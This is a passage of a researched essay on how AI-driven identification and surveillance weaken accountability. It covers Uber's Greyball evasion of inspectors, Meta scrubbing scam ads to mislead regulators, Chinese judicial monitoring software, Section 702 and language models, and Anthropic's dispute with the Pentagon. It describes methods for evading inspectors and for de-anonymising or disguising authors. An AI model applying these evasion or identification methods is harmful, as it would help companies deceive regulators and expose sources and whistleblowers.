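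- Public profiles. If these clues were not enough, employees searched social media.

Uber then tagged the account and showed the official a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" that did not exist. If the official managed to book a real car, the driver soon cancelled.

#### What happened in Portland

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. On 5 December a city officer booked four rides from outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The officer described this in a sworn statement for the city's lawsuit against Uber, but the city did not learn why the drivers had cancelled until more than two years later.

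After the newspaper's revelation, the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) reported that Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts. The bureau identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials, a precision of about 94%. The tool's recall is unknown because nobody counted the officials it missed. Three of the tagged users asked for rides, and Uber denied 29 requests in two weeks.

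The bureau also asked 60 other agencies about their experience. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using such software, and four said they had evidence. Agencies that had noticed something may have been more likely to reply, so these figures cannot show how common the practice was.

To check whether Uber or its rival Lyft was still evading inspectors, the bureau compared two kinds of inspection. In the city, officers posed as customers and ordered cars through the app, so a company that recognised them could send its best drivers. At the airport, officers walked up to waiting drivers, so the company could not choose whom they inspected. Drivers failed at similar rates in both places from April 2015 onwards, and the drivers sent to officers in the city were not noticeably older or more experienced than those at the airport. The bureau concluded that it had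 no evidence of further evasion, but noted that it could not rule it out.

Other regulators could copy this comparison. It needs some inspections that the company cannot see coming, and enough of them to reveal a difference.

Uber said in March 2017 that it would stop using its Greyball tool against officials, according to Fortune's *Uber's Greyball Backfire* (2017). Portland closed its investigation that September without finding further wrongdoing, Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017) reported. The city had already banned companies from blocking its officers, and its transportation bureau recommended fines or the loss of a permit for any company that tried.

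#### Why mistakes cost the evader little

Greyball relied on simple rules and on employees who visited shops and read social media profiles. AI could read the profiles instead, and learn from past inspections which accounts behave like an inspector's. A company could then look for inspectors in every city where it operates, without local staff.

False positives matter much less here than in leak tracing. A company that dismisses the wrong employee may end up in court, but one that sends an ordinary customer a ghost car loses only a fare. Suppose 100 of a city's 100,000 users are inspectors, and a tool flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,000 ordinary customers, so only about 8% of the users it flags will be inspectors, but the company can still hide from 90% of the inspectors while losing fares from only 1% of its customers.

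The same reasoning applies to cameras at a factory gate. If the system misidentifies a delivery driver as an inspector, the managers tidy up unnecessarily.

An inspector whom the company has recognised can still rely on workers' complaints, if workers dare to make them. Regulators can also send officers from elsewhere or inspect records instead of sites, but records help only if the company does not control what they show.

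### Platforms that control what auditors can see

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found a way to mislead regulators without identifying any of them. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents about Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms. Japanese regulators were using the database to check how many scam ads Meta allowed, and Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

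Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched most often to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the searches returned no scam ads for four days in a row. Japan did not introduce the rules, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

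A Meta spokesman said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, and some people in Japan probably avoided a scam as a result. But the regulators were using a few searches as a sample. Once Meta had removed the ads those searches would find, the regulators could no longer use a result of zero to judge the rest of the ads.

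The documents describe keyword searches, not AI. A language model could predict what a regulator will search for next, including terms nobody has tried yet. It could also look for scam ads everywhere, which would solve the problem that worried the regulators, but Meta would lose the revenue from those ads.

Facebook dealt more bluntly with researchers at New York University, whose Ad Observatory project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political ads they saw. Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy a letter demanding that they stop. In August 2021 it shut down their accounts. Edelson said it did so hours after they told Facebook they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, according to Flux's *Facebook cut accounts of researchers examining its political ads* (2021). More than two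 dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project also lost access.

Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told the company's chief executive that this was inaccurate. In a letter to Facebook, senators quoted Levine as saying that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and asked what evidence the company had that the project exposed the data of people who had not agreed to take part (U.S. Senate, 2021). A browser extension can expose such data, so the concern had some basis, but the reason Facebook gave for acting on it was wrong.

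Facebook knew these researchers by name, so it did not need AI to find them. An auditor who secretly uses test accounts that pose as ordinary users is harder to spot. But platforms already use automated systems to detect fake accounts, mostly for good reasons, and those systems could also catch test accounts. A platform could then block the auditors or, as Uber did, show them something different.

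### Software that compares judges' rulings

China's courts are the clearest current example of AI applied to the officials who decide cases, and the court system itself does the monitoring. The Diplomat (2019) described two tools that Chinese courts were then developing. One showed judges earlier rulings in similar cases, and the other, an "abnormal judgment warning", flagged rulings that differed greatly from those earlier ones. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen quoted an official of the Supreme People's Court who said the courts' AI system had reached every working judge's desk.

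Some courts now require judges to run an algorithmic search for similar cases before they rule, according to fieldwork reported in the University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026). The software warns judges when a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some versions propose a correction. The court's leaders, rather than the law, often decide what counts as a similar case. One provincial court described the change as moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

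The courts have good reasons to want consistency. Two people who commit the same crime should not receive very different sentences, and an unusual ruling may be a sign of bribery. Software like this might have flagged some of the judges Montesinos bribed.

The software also makes some rulings harder to give than others. Suppose judges sided with the local government in 95 of 100 earlier lawsuits over land. A judge who sides with a farmer in the next one gets a warning and has to justify the draft, while a judge who sides with the government does not. Each ruling for the government then joins the database and makes the next ruling for a farmer look more unusual. Penney argues that uncertain people do what they believe others would do, and this software shows judges what others did.

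China's top judge, Zhang Jun, said in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear responsibility for rulings, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). This may not free judges from the software, because a judge who is personally responsible for mistakes may feel safer following its suggestion. A better test of the software's influence would be whether rulings against the government became rarer in courts that introduced the warnings than in courts that had not yet.

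Superiors reviewed Chinese judges' work long before software did, but they could read only some of the drafts. Software can compare every draft with thousands of earlier cases before the judge signs it.

A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they decide cases, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban makes it harder for a company to sell rankings of judges, or for a rich litigant to find out which ones are most likely to give way. It also prevents journalists and researchers from holding judges to account by showing, for example, that a particular judge rejects nearly every asylum claim. The ban probably restrains researchers and legal publishers more than people who profile judges in order to pressure them, because those people would not publish their results.

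## What protects accountability work, and how well it holds

France's ban on profiling judges restricts how people may use public court rulings. Other protections apply earlier, stopping a powerful actor from collecting data or linking it to a name. Much depends on who enforces these protections, because one that only the government can enforce is of little use against that government.

| Protection | What it blocks | Who enforces it |
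|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some identification by face, some collection of photographs | Courts, national regulators |
| Biometric laws in US states | Collection of face scans by companies | The people scanned, or the state's attorney general |
| US warrant rule | Collection by the state | Judges |
| Rules on foreign-intelligence data | Some collection and searches | A secret court and the agencies themselves |
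| A supplier's terms | Use of its AI for surveillance | The supplier, through its contract |
| Secure submission systems and encryption | Collection of messages and contacts | Sources and reporters |
| Hiding one's writing style | Identification by text | The writer |

Whistleblower law, press-protection law and New York's section 40-b cover particular groups of people. The protections in the table are more general.

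### Face recognition under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The listed crimes include sabotage, so a government might try to use that exception against protesters by calling a blockade sabotage.

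The EU AI Act's ban on police facial recognition covers only live use, so police who want to know who attended a protest can wait and search the recordings. The act requires approval for many such searches, but the EU has moved to postpone that rule from August 2026 to December 2027. The act also exempts national security work, which governments usually take to include hunting for leakers.

Companies may not build face databases by scraping pictures from the internet, but the act leaves their use of live recognition mostly to data protection law, which can be strict. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces to find people courts had banned from its shops.

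In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban events such as Budapest Pride and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The EU's AI Act lets police use live face recognition to find suspects only for listed crimes, and attending a banned march is not one of them. But that limit does not apply when police compare photographs afterwards. Well over 100,000 people marched that June anyway, so many that each had little reason to expect a fine, and the police later said they would not punish them.

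### Biometric laws in American states

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition. The strictest state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face or fingerprint. Anyone scanned without consent can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that people who sue do not have to show any other harm.

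These sums could have stopped the lawyer ban at Madison Square Garden. To find a banned lawyer, the cameras have to scan everyone who comes in. If the arena were in Chicago and scanned 19,000 visitors in one night without written consent, it could owe $19 million at the lower rate. In New York, the company risked only about $500 each time it turned a ticket holder away. New York City's biometric law requires businesses to post a sign and forbids them to sell the data, but it does not stop them from using the data to keep people out.

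Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but only the state's attorney general can enforce them. This can work, as when Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, but an attorney general may be reluctant to sue a political ally. The Illinois law does not apply to public agencies or to contractors working for them, so it restricts shops and arenas but not the police.

### Warrants, and data for sale

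In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain months of a person's phone location records, even though a phone company holds them. The June 2026 ruling on geofence data applied similar reasoning to police requests for location data on everyone near a particular place. Neither case settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy such data from a broker.

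The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it had let its staff search location data from American phones five times in two and a half years, according to Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*. The number of searches is a weaker measure of intrusion when AI carries them out, since a single instruction to list everyone who regularly visits a newspaper's office could cover thousands of people. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models on Americans in this way. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a brief to a federal appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect people when agencies apply AI to data they already hold.

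In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) proposes limiting the analysis of surveillance data as well as its collection. He suggests that courts let police search recorded video only after someone has reported a crime, and only for people or places clearly connected with it. He would also consider allowing searches only for serious crimes, because pervasive cameras will record nearly everyone speeding or jaywalking, which gives police a lawful excuse to arrest whomever they like. Under such a rule, an officer could not search the footage simply to find out who had filmed an arrest. However, the rule would not stop an agency from searching in secret unless someone outside the agency could inspect its logs.

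### Foreign intelligence and language models

Reporters and human rights lawyers often talk to people abroad whom an intelligence agency may be watching. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies and cables without a warrant for each person. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agency collects that message too.

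A special court approves the general rules for this collection instead of individual targets. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes three sets of rules:

- Targeting rules require analysts to have reason to believe that the person they target is a foreigner abroad.
- Minimisation rules require agencies to delete irrelevant information about Americans and usually to hide their names before sharing the rest.
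- Query rules govern how analysts search what the agency has collected.

Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models on this data erodes the rules that protect Americans. Much of the debate about the query rules concerns searches that use an American's name or phone number, which are easy to recognise as searches for an American. A search engine built on a language model needs no name or keyword. An analyst could ask which of a foreign official's contacts seem to be talking to the press, and the answer might name an American reporter even though the analyst typed no American's name.

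Minimisation may weaken in a similar way. An unopened, irrelevant message does little harm in an archive that analysts search by keyword, but a model that processes each message on arrival can connect it with others. People often cannot explain why such a model ranked one message above another. The Texas note suggests that the agencies' systems probably resemble search engines that use such models, though this is an inference from heavily redacted documents.

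The note proposes "human observability" as the threshold for judging whether an automated step is lawful. This is practical, since agencies could hardly run a modern database if every automatic step counted as a search. But a source who worries about being found will care about what the system could show an analyst later, even if nobody has looked yet.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the first time Congress had let it lapse, but surveillance under existing approvals can continue until March 2027, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check*. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports an effort to extend it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress, which Baratta expects would probably reform it. According to Lawfare, one court has held that searching Section 702 data for Americans requires a warrant, while others have disagreed.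 If Congress required a warrant for searches by name, it would still have to decide what counts as a search for a person.

### People who cannot prove they were watched

American courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They said the government was likely to intercept their conversations with people abroad, and that they had already paid for flights to meet clients and sources in person instead. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing.

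The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". In its view, the plaintiffs' fear depended on five uncertain steps:

1. The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 rather than some other power.
3. The special court would approve the surveillance.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those intercepted.

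If each of the five steps had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only 59%. The majority also said that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money on precautions against an injury that might never happen. The dissent answered that the interception was as likely as most events that common sense leads people to expect.

The requirement that harm be "certainly impending" conflicts with how deterrence works. Under the deterrence formula, a 10% chance of identification can be enough to silence an employee, but a court following *Clapper* would call that risk speculative. It would also treat the cost of flying to meet sources in person as self-inflicted, although avoiding phones and email is a typical chilling effect.

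Leaks have helped some people sue. After Snowden leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records, the ACLU, a Verizon customer, could show that the government had collected its data. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that programme unlawful. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had no such document about its own traffic. An appeals court dismissed its challenge to the NSA in 2021 because a full defence would have revealed state secrets.

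In practice, courts can often review secret surveillance only after a whistleblower exposes it, and surveillance makes whistleblowers easier to catch. AI adds to the problem because people get no notice when a model analyses purchased data about their location, and the analysis leaves no trace on their phones. Illinois lets people sue a company simply for scanning them without consent, but they still have to find out that it happened.

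### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also refuse to let the government use its AI for surveillance. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses instead.

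According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

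On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic's refusal covered less than the phrase "mass surveillance" might suggest. The company allowed its model to analyse foreign intelligence. *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, quotes a news report that Anthropic would also let the NSA use the model on classified material collected under FISA. The group points out that such material includes Americans' messages. According to the same news report, the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations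 and web browsing.

Anthropic could not check how the Pentagon used its model. The California court found that the restriction was purely contractual and that the company could not see the Pentagon's requests.

#### Two rulings on one dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length from the second ruling.

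| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Motive for the government's action | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Struck down that designation | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

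The rulings differ in large part because the two laws differ. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law, but it held that the 2018 law requires no bad intent, so a supplier that shapes its model's behaviour through training can be a risk even if it means well.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force. It suggested that the company was a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. A day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The appeals court found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its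 exclusion, which it attributed to the contract dispute.

The Pentagon's demand came from a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of essential software. The Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from someone else, which Lin's ruling left it free to do. Hegseth went much further by trying to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

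On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What a refusal achieves

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. By 2 March OpenAI had a contract to put its AI on classified systems. If three companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all three would refuse only one time in eight. A government can also download an open model and run it without asking anyone.

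According to Just Security, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids intentional use of its software for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Another clause forbids only "unconstrained" monitoring of their private information, and Just Security questions what "intentionally" and "unconstrained" mean. OpenAI has accepted much the same restriction that Anthropic wanted if the Pentagon reads these terms strictly, but if it reads them loosely, Anthropic's refusal has mainly changed which company supplies the software.

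Anthropic's refusal slowed the Pentagon, which gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. The public also learned that the Pentagon would not accept a ban on mass surveillance in the company's terms, which led Just Security to draft questions for Congress. By revealing this, the company acted somewhat like a whistleblower, and the government's response could deter others. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the Washington ruling, warned that any replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

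### Secure submission, encryption and hidden style

Sources and reporters can protect themselves without relying on a court or a supplier, but each tool hides only some of the traces they leave. SecureDrop, a submission system maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, lets a source send files to a newsroom through the anonymity network Tor. The newsroom never learns the source's internet address, so prosecutors cannot get it from the newsroom.

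An employer's own records can still identify a source. In 2017 the NSA contractor Reality Winner mailed a classified report to The Intercept. The agency found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. Sending the report through SecureDrop would not have hidden the record of who printed it.

Using a rare tool can also attract attention. When a Harvard student emailed a bomb hoax through Tor in 2013, investigators looked for people who had used Tor on the university's network around that time, and the student confessed. Tor had hidden the message's route, but few people on campus were using it. The Guardian addressed this problem in June 2025 by adding a messaging system to its regular news app. Every copy of the app sends similar encrypted traffic, so someone watching the network cannot tell which readers are writing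 to a reporter.

Encryption also protects stored data until someone unlocks the device. FBI agents could not get into Hannah Natanson's iPhone, which was in Apple's high-security Lockdown Mode, according to a government court filing. They did open one of her laptops with her fingerprint.

#### Writing like someone else

Stylometry software compares the style of an anonymous text with texts by known authors to identify its author. In a 2012 study, Michael Brennan and colleagues asked people with no training to disguise their writing, which reduced the software's accuracy to the level of guessing. Automatically translating a text into another language and back did not disguise it well.

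Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, compared four automatic methods of disguising who wrote a text: translation, paraphrasing, rewriting by a language model in the voice of an invented person, and inserting hidden or lookalike characters and alternative spellings. He applied them alone and in combination to one essay, then used software to pick the author from three candidates. Inserting characters worked best. Dilworth concedes that routine text cleaning could undo it, so it would probably fail against an investigator who expects it.

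The test was also small. The software learned from eight texts, five of them by the true author, and one of those was the original essay. The results cannot show how well the methods would hide one employee among 5,000.

Hiding one's writing style also leaves other clues in place. Lermen and colleagues built a method that identifies forum users from what they write about, such as their jobs and interests. Removing such details would help, but a reporter needs some of them to check the story. If Ruth, the invented safety engineer, leaves out which valve failed and in which test, she is harder to find but also much harder to believe.

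### The same tools in watchdogs' hands

The strongest argument against treating AI as a threat to accountability is that watchdogs can use it too. They have often had more documents than they could read and far fewer staff than the organisations they investigate.

In November 2025 Congress passed a law requiring the US Justice Department to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department released more than three million pages on 30 January 2026, and news organisations used AI to help search them. At a minute per page, reading them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Brazil's federal audit court uses a similar tool, called Alice, to check new public tenders for signs of irregularities, which would be impossible by hand across a government that size.

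People have also begun to identify officials. In June 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that matches a photograph of a Los Angeles police officer to official portraits released as public records. That August, Politico reported that a group led by Dominick Skinner, an activist living in the Netherlands, was using AI to reconstruct the faces of masked US immigration officers and searching for matches online. Skinner said the group had identified at least 20 officers. A reconstructed face is partly a guess, so this method can easily identify the wrong person.

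Identification can deter abuse as well as criticism. An officer may hesitate to beat someone if they expect bystanders to learn their name, just as a whistleblower may hesitate to speak if they expect to be identified.

#### Who gains more?

Suppose a company holds ten million internal messages and a reporter has obtained 10,000 of them. At 50 words a message, the reporter could read the whole leak in about 33 hours without AI. The company would have needed more than 33,000 hours to read its archive, so it never tried. AI saves the reporter a week of reading, but it lets the company read the whole archive for the first time. Watchdogs gain more from AI when they receive millions of pages at once, as with the Epstein files, but that usually takes an enormous leak or a law that forces the holder to publish.

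Mistakes also have worse consequences for a newspaper than for an employer looking for a leaker. A newspaper that names the wrong officer may face a libel suit and lose its readers' trust, so it has to check every match. An employer can quietly pass over 51 suspects for promotion to punish one leaker.

A reporter's one advantage is that a single true story can be enough. Montesinos had bribed judges, politicians and the large television channels, yet a tape aired by one small station brought him down. But a watchdog has to persuade somebody with the power to act on its evidence, while a company can dismiss an employee itself.

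A government can also pressure companies to remove the public's tools. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. The officers kept their own app, Mobile Fortify, which scans a person's face and searches government databases for a match.

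## Whether weakened checks lead to concentrated power

A government that can scan protesters' faces while its critics lose their own apps has an advantage over them, but voters, judges or its own party may still remove it. Cheap identification leads to power concentration only if all of these things happen:

1. Identifying people becomes cheap.
2. Powerful actors use it against the people that accountability institutions depend on.
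3. Enough of those people stop speaking, suing or investigating.
4. The institutions cannot replace them or find another way to work.
5. The actor uses the lack of scrutiny to gain control that lasts.

The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the late ones.

| Step | Evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identification is cheap | Strong | Tests on faces and online accounts show it, though people who write little online remain hard to find |
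| Actors use it against these people | Moderate | Madison Square Garden barred lawyers, and US intelligence officials reportedly planned to search staff messages with AI, but none of the known cases confirms that AI found a source |
| Enough of them stop | Moderate where punishment is severe, weak elsewhere | Safety complaints from Hispanic workers fell when they had more reason to fear deportation, but most experiments find small effects and none has tested leak tracing |
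| Institutions fail to adapt | Mixed | Large US law firms took a smaller share of cases against the government in 2025, but smaller firms took on many of them |
| Control lasts | Weak | Police use of AI seems to reduce protest in China, where the ruling party already faced few checks |

The steps are not independent. A government willing to seize a reporter's phone is also more likely to ignore a court that objects, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the chance that all five steps happen.

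Accounts of AI searches for disloyal staff often rely on unnamed sources. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Trump appointees told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team planned to use AI to scan staff messages for language hostile to Musk or President Trump. The agency called the report "categorically false". Brookings adds that American employers face few legal limits on monitoring work computers and often do not have to disclose it, so outsiders would rarely learn of such searches.

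### How many witnesses fear has to silence

If 20 people know about a fraud and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 60% |

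A large number of potential witnesses protects the system even when nearly all of them are afraid to report. If 200 people each have a 1% chance of reporting a fraud, it will probably come out. The company would have to lower each person's chance to 0.1% to cut the chance of exposure to 18%.

Halving each insider's chance of reporting does more damage when an institution needs two witnesses. With 20 insiders, it cuts the chance of at least one report by a little over a third and the chance of at least two by two-thirds. Newspapers often want a second source, as in the invented case of Ruth and the brake valve.

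An actor seeking lasting power usually has more than one thing to hide. If it runs five schemes, each with an independent 18% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 63%. Taking control of a country also requires the help of many officials, police officers and judges, each of whom is a potential witness.

### When everyone is frightened at once

The table assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose 200 people know about a fraud. Half the time, the company has just publicly punished somebody and nobody dares to speak. The rest of the time, each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of exposure falls from 87% to 49%. More witnesses would barely help, because the chance of exposure cannot exceed 50% if everyone stays silent half the time.

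Surveillance software can make this problem worse because a tool that reads every message gives all the staff reason to worry at once, while an informer frightens only the people who might know the informer.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) draws on research showing that people hide their opposition when they expect punishment, so nobody knows how many others agree with them. Committed opponents are more likely to organise a protest, and they can bring in people who would not have started one. An employer or government that can identify the few committed opponents may not need to frighten everyone else.

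For example, suppose one of 20 insiders has a 40% chance of reporting a fraud and the others have a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 50%. If the company identifies the likely reporter and moves them to another office before they learn of the fraud, that chance falls to 17%. If the company instead frightens the other 19 into silence, it falls only to 40%. ChatGPT described a product that would estimate how likely each employee was to complain, but nobody has shown that such predictions work.

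### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. They compared government contracts for face recognition with 9,267 events from news reports between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands for policy changes and threats of boycotts.

Local police bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest rose, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would mislead. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. Rain or thunder affects whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China, and police purchases do not affect the weather. They asked whether weather that normally leads to more unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more face recognition.

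The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, a typical difference between places. It was at least halved where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks bought. This makes it less likely that richer or more modern local governments explain the result.

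The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with an uncertainty range in the main analysis from almost no reduction to about half. Unlike the weather, purchases of face recognition were a choice, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several possible differences, including police hiring and local politicians' career prospects. The true effect would be smaller if police who bought more AI were also better at keeping unrest out of the news, but Beraja and colleagues argue that censors mostly leave news of local unrest alone.

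The data cannot show why there was less unrest. Police may have arrested organisers early, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. Beraja and colleagues also do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

Police departments hired fewer people after buying AI, and more of the new staff worked at desks instead of on patrol. Firms that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore help pay for tools that other governments buy.

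### The Golden Shield

China began building digital surveillance before face recognition worked well. Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, whose first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. This use of identity checks to keep complaints from reaching officials who could act on them doesn't need AI.

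Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by spending on welfare. Better information lets the ruler arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else.

The government completed the system in some places earlier than in others, so Xu could compare how they changed. Counties with a completed first phase spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than the others, a range based on two methods that should give a lower and an upper limit. A later phase installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, and the number of recorded political prisoners there nearly doubled relative to other counties. Farm output and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in counties with cameras.

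The absolute numbers were small. The average county had 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year, and the cameras added about 0.1 per county, or roughly 66 a year across the pilot counties. The increase could still matter a great deal if police targeted people who organise others.

By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that police may have arrested most dissidents already, or that people may have learned to hide. The first explanation would point to lasting power, because surveillance worked and the government needs fewer arrests, while the second would mean that its advantage has worn off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and revise their view of the risk.

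Xu and Beraja and colleagues both studied a country where one party ruled without independent courts before the new technology arrived. Their results are good evidence that surveillance helps an existing autocracy, but they provide little evidence about whether it could turn a democracy into one.

### What the Stasi left behind

East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks in history, and its government still fell. In the 1980s, about 1% of the population secretly informed on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi, the state security ministry. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied how this surveillance affected people after reunification with West Germany in 1990.

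East Germany's central government set nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how heavily to spy on its own area. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border therefore differed mainly in their number of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared these counties and used the average level of spying elsewhere in each district to remove the influence of local conditions, such as a town having more informers because it had more dissidents.

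Counties with one standard deviation more informers, a difference of over a third of the average number, had a tenth of a standard deviation less trust in strangers. Their residents earned €84 less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote.

This is evidence that surveillance can weaken accountability even after the people who ordered it have lost power. People who trust neither strangers nor institutions are likely to send fewer tips to regulators and newspapers. However, the study cannot show whether the Stasi prolonged the regime's life, because nobody can observe how long the regime would have lasted with fewer informers.

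Cameras and software may damage trust less than informers do, because they do not require friends to betray one another. They could also provoke less resentment, which might let a government keep them running for longer.

### Routes that need fewer people

Surveillance makes witnesses less likely to report abuses, and automation can also replace the people who would have witnessed them. Tokson argues that AI policing reduces the number of officers a ruler has to persuade, and that machines, unlike people, don't refuse orders or expose abuses. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Staff and politicians blocked the doors, and the soldiers did not fire on them. Tokson doubts that an automated force would have held back.

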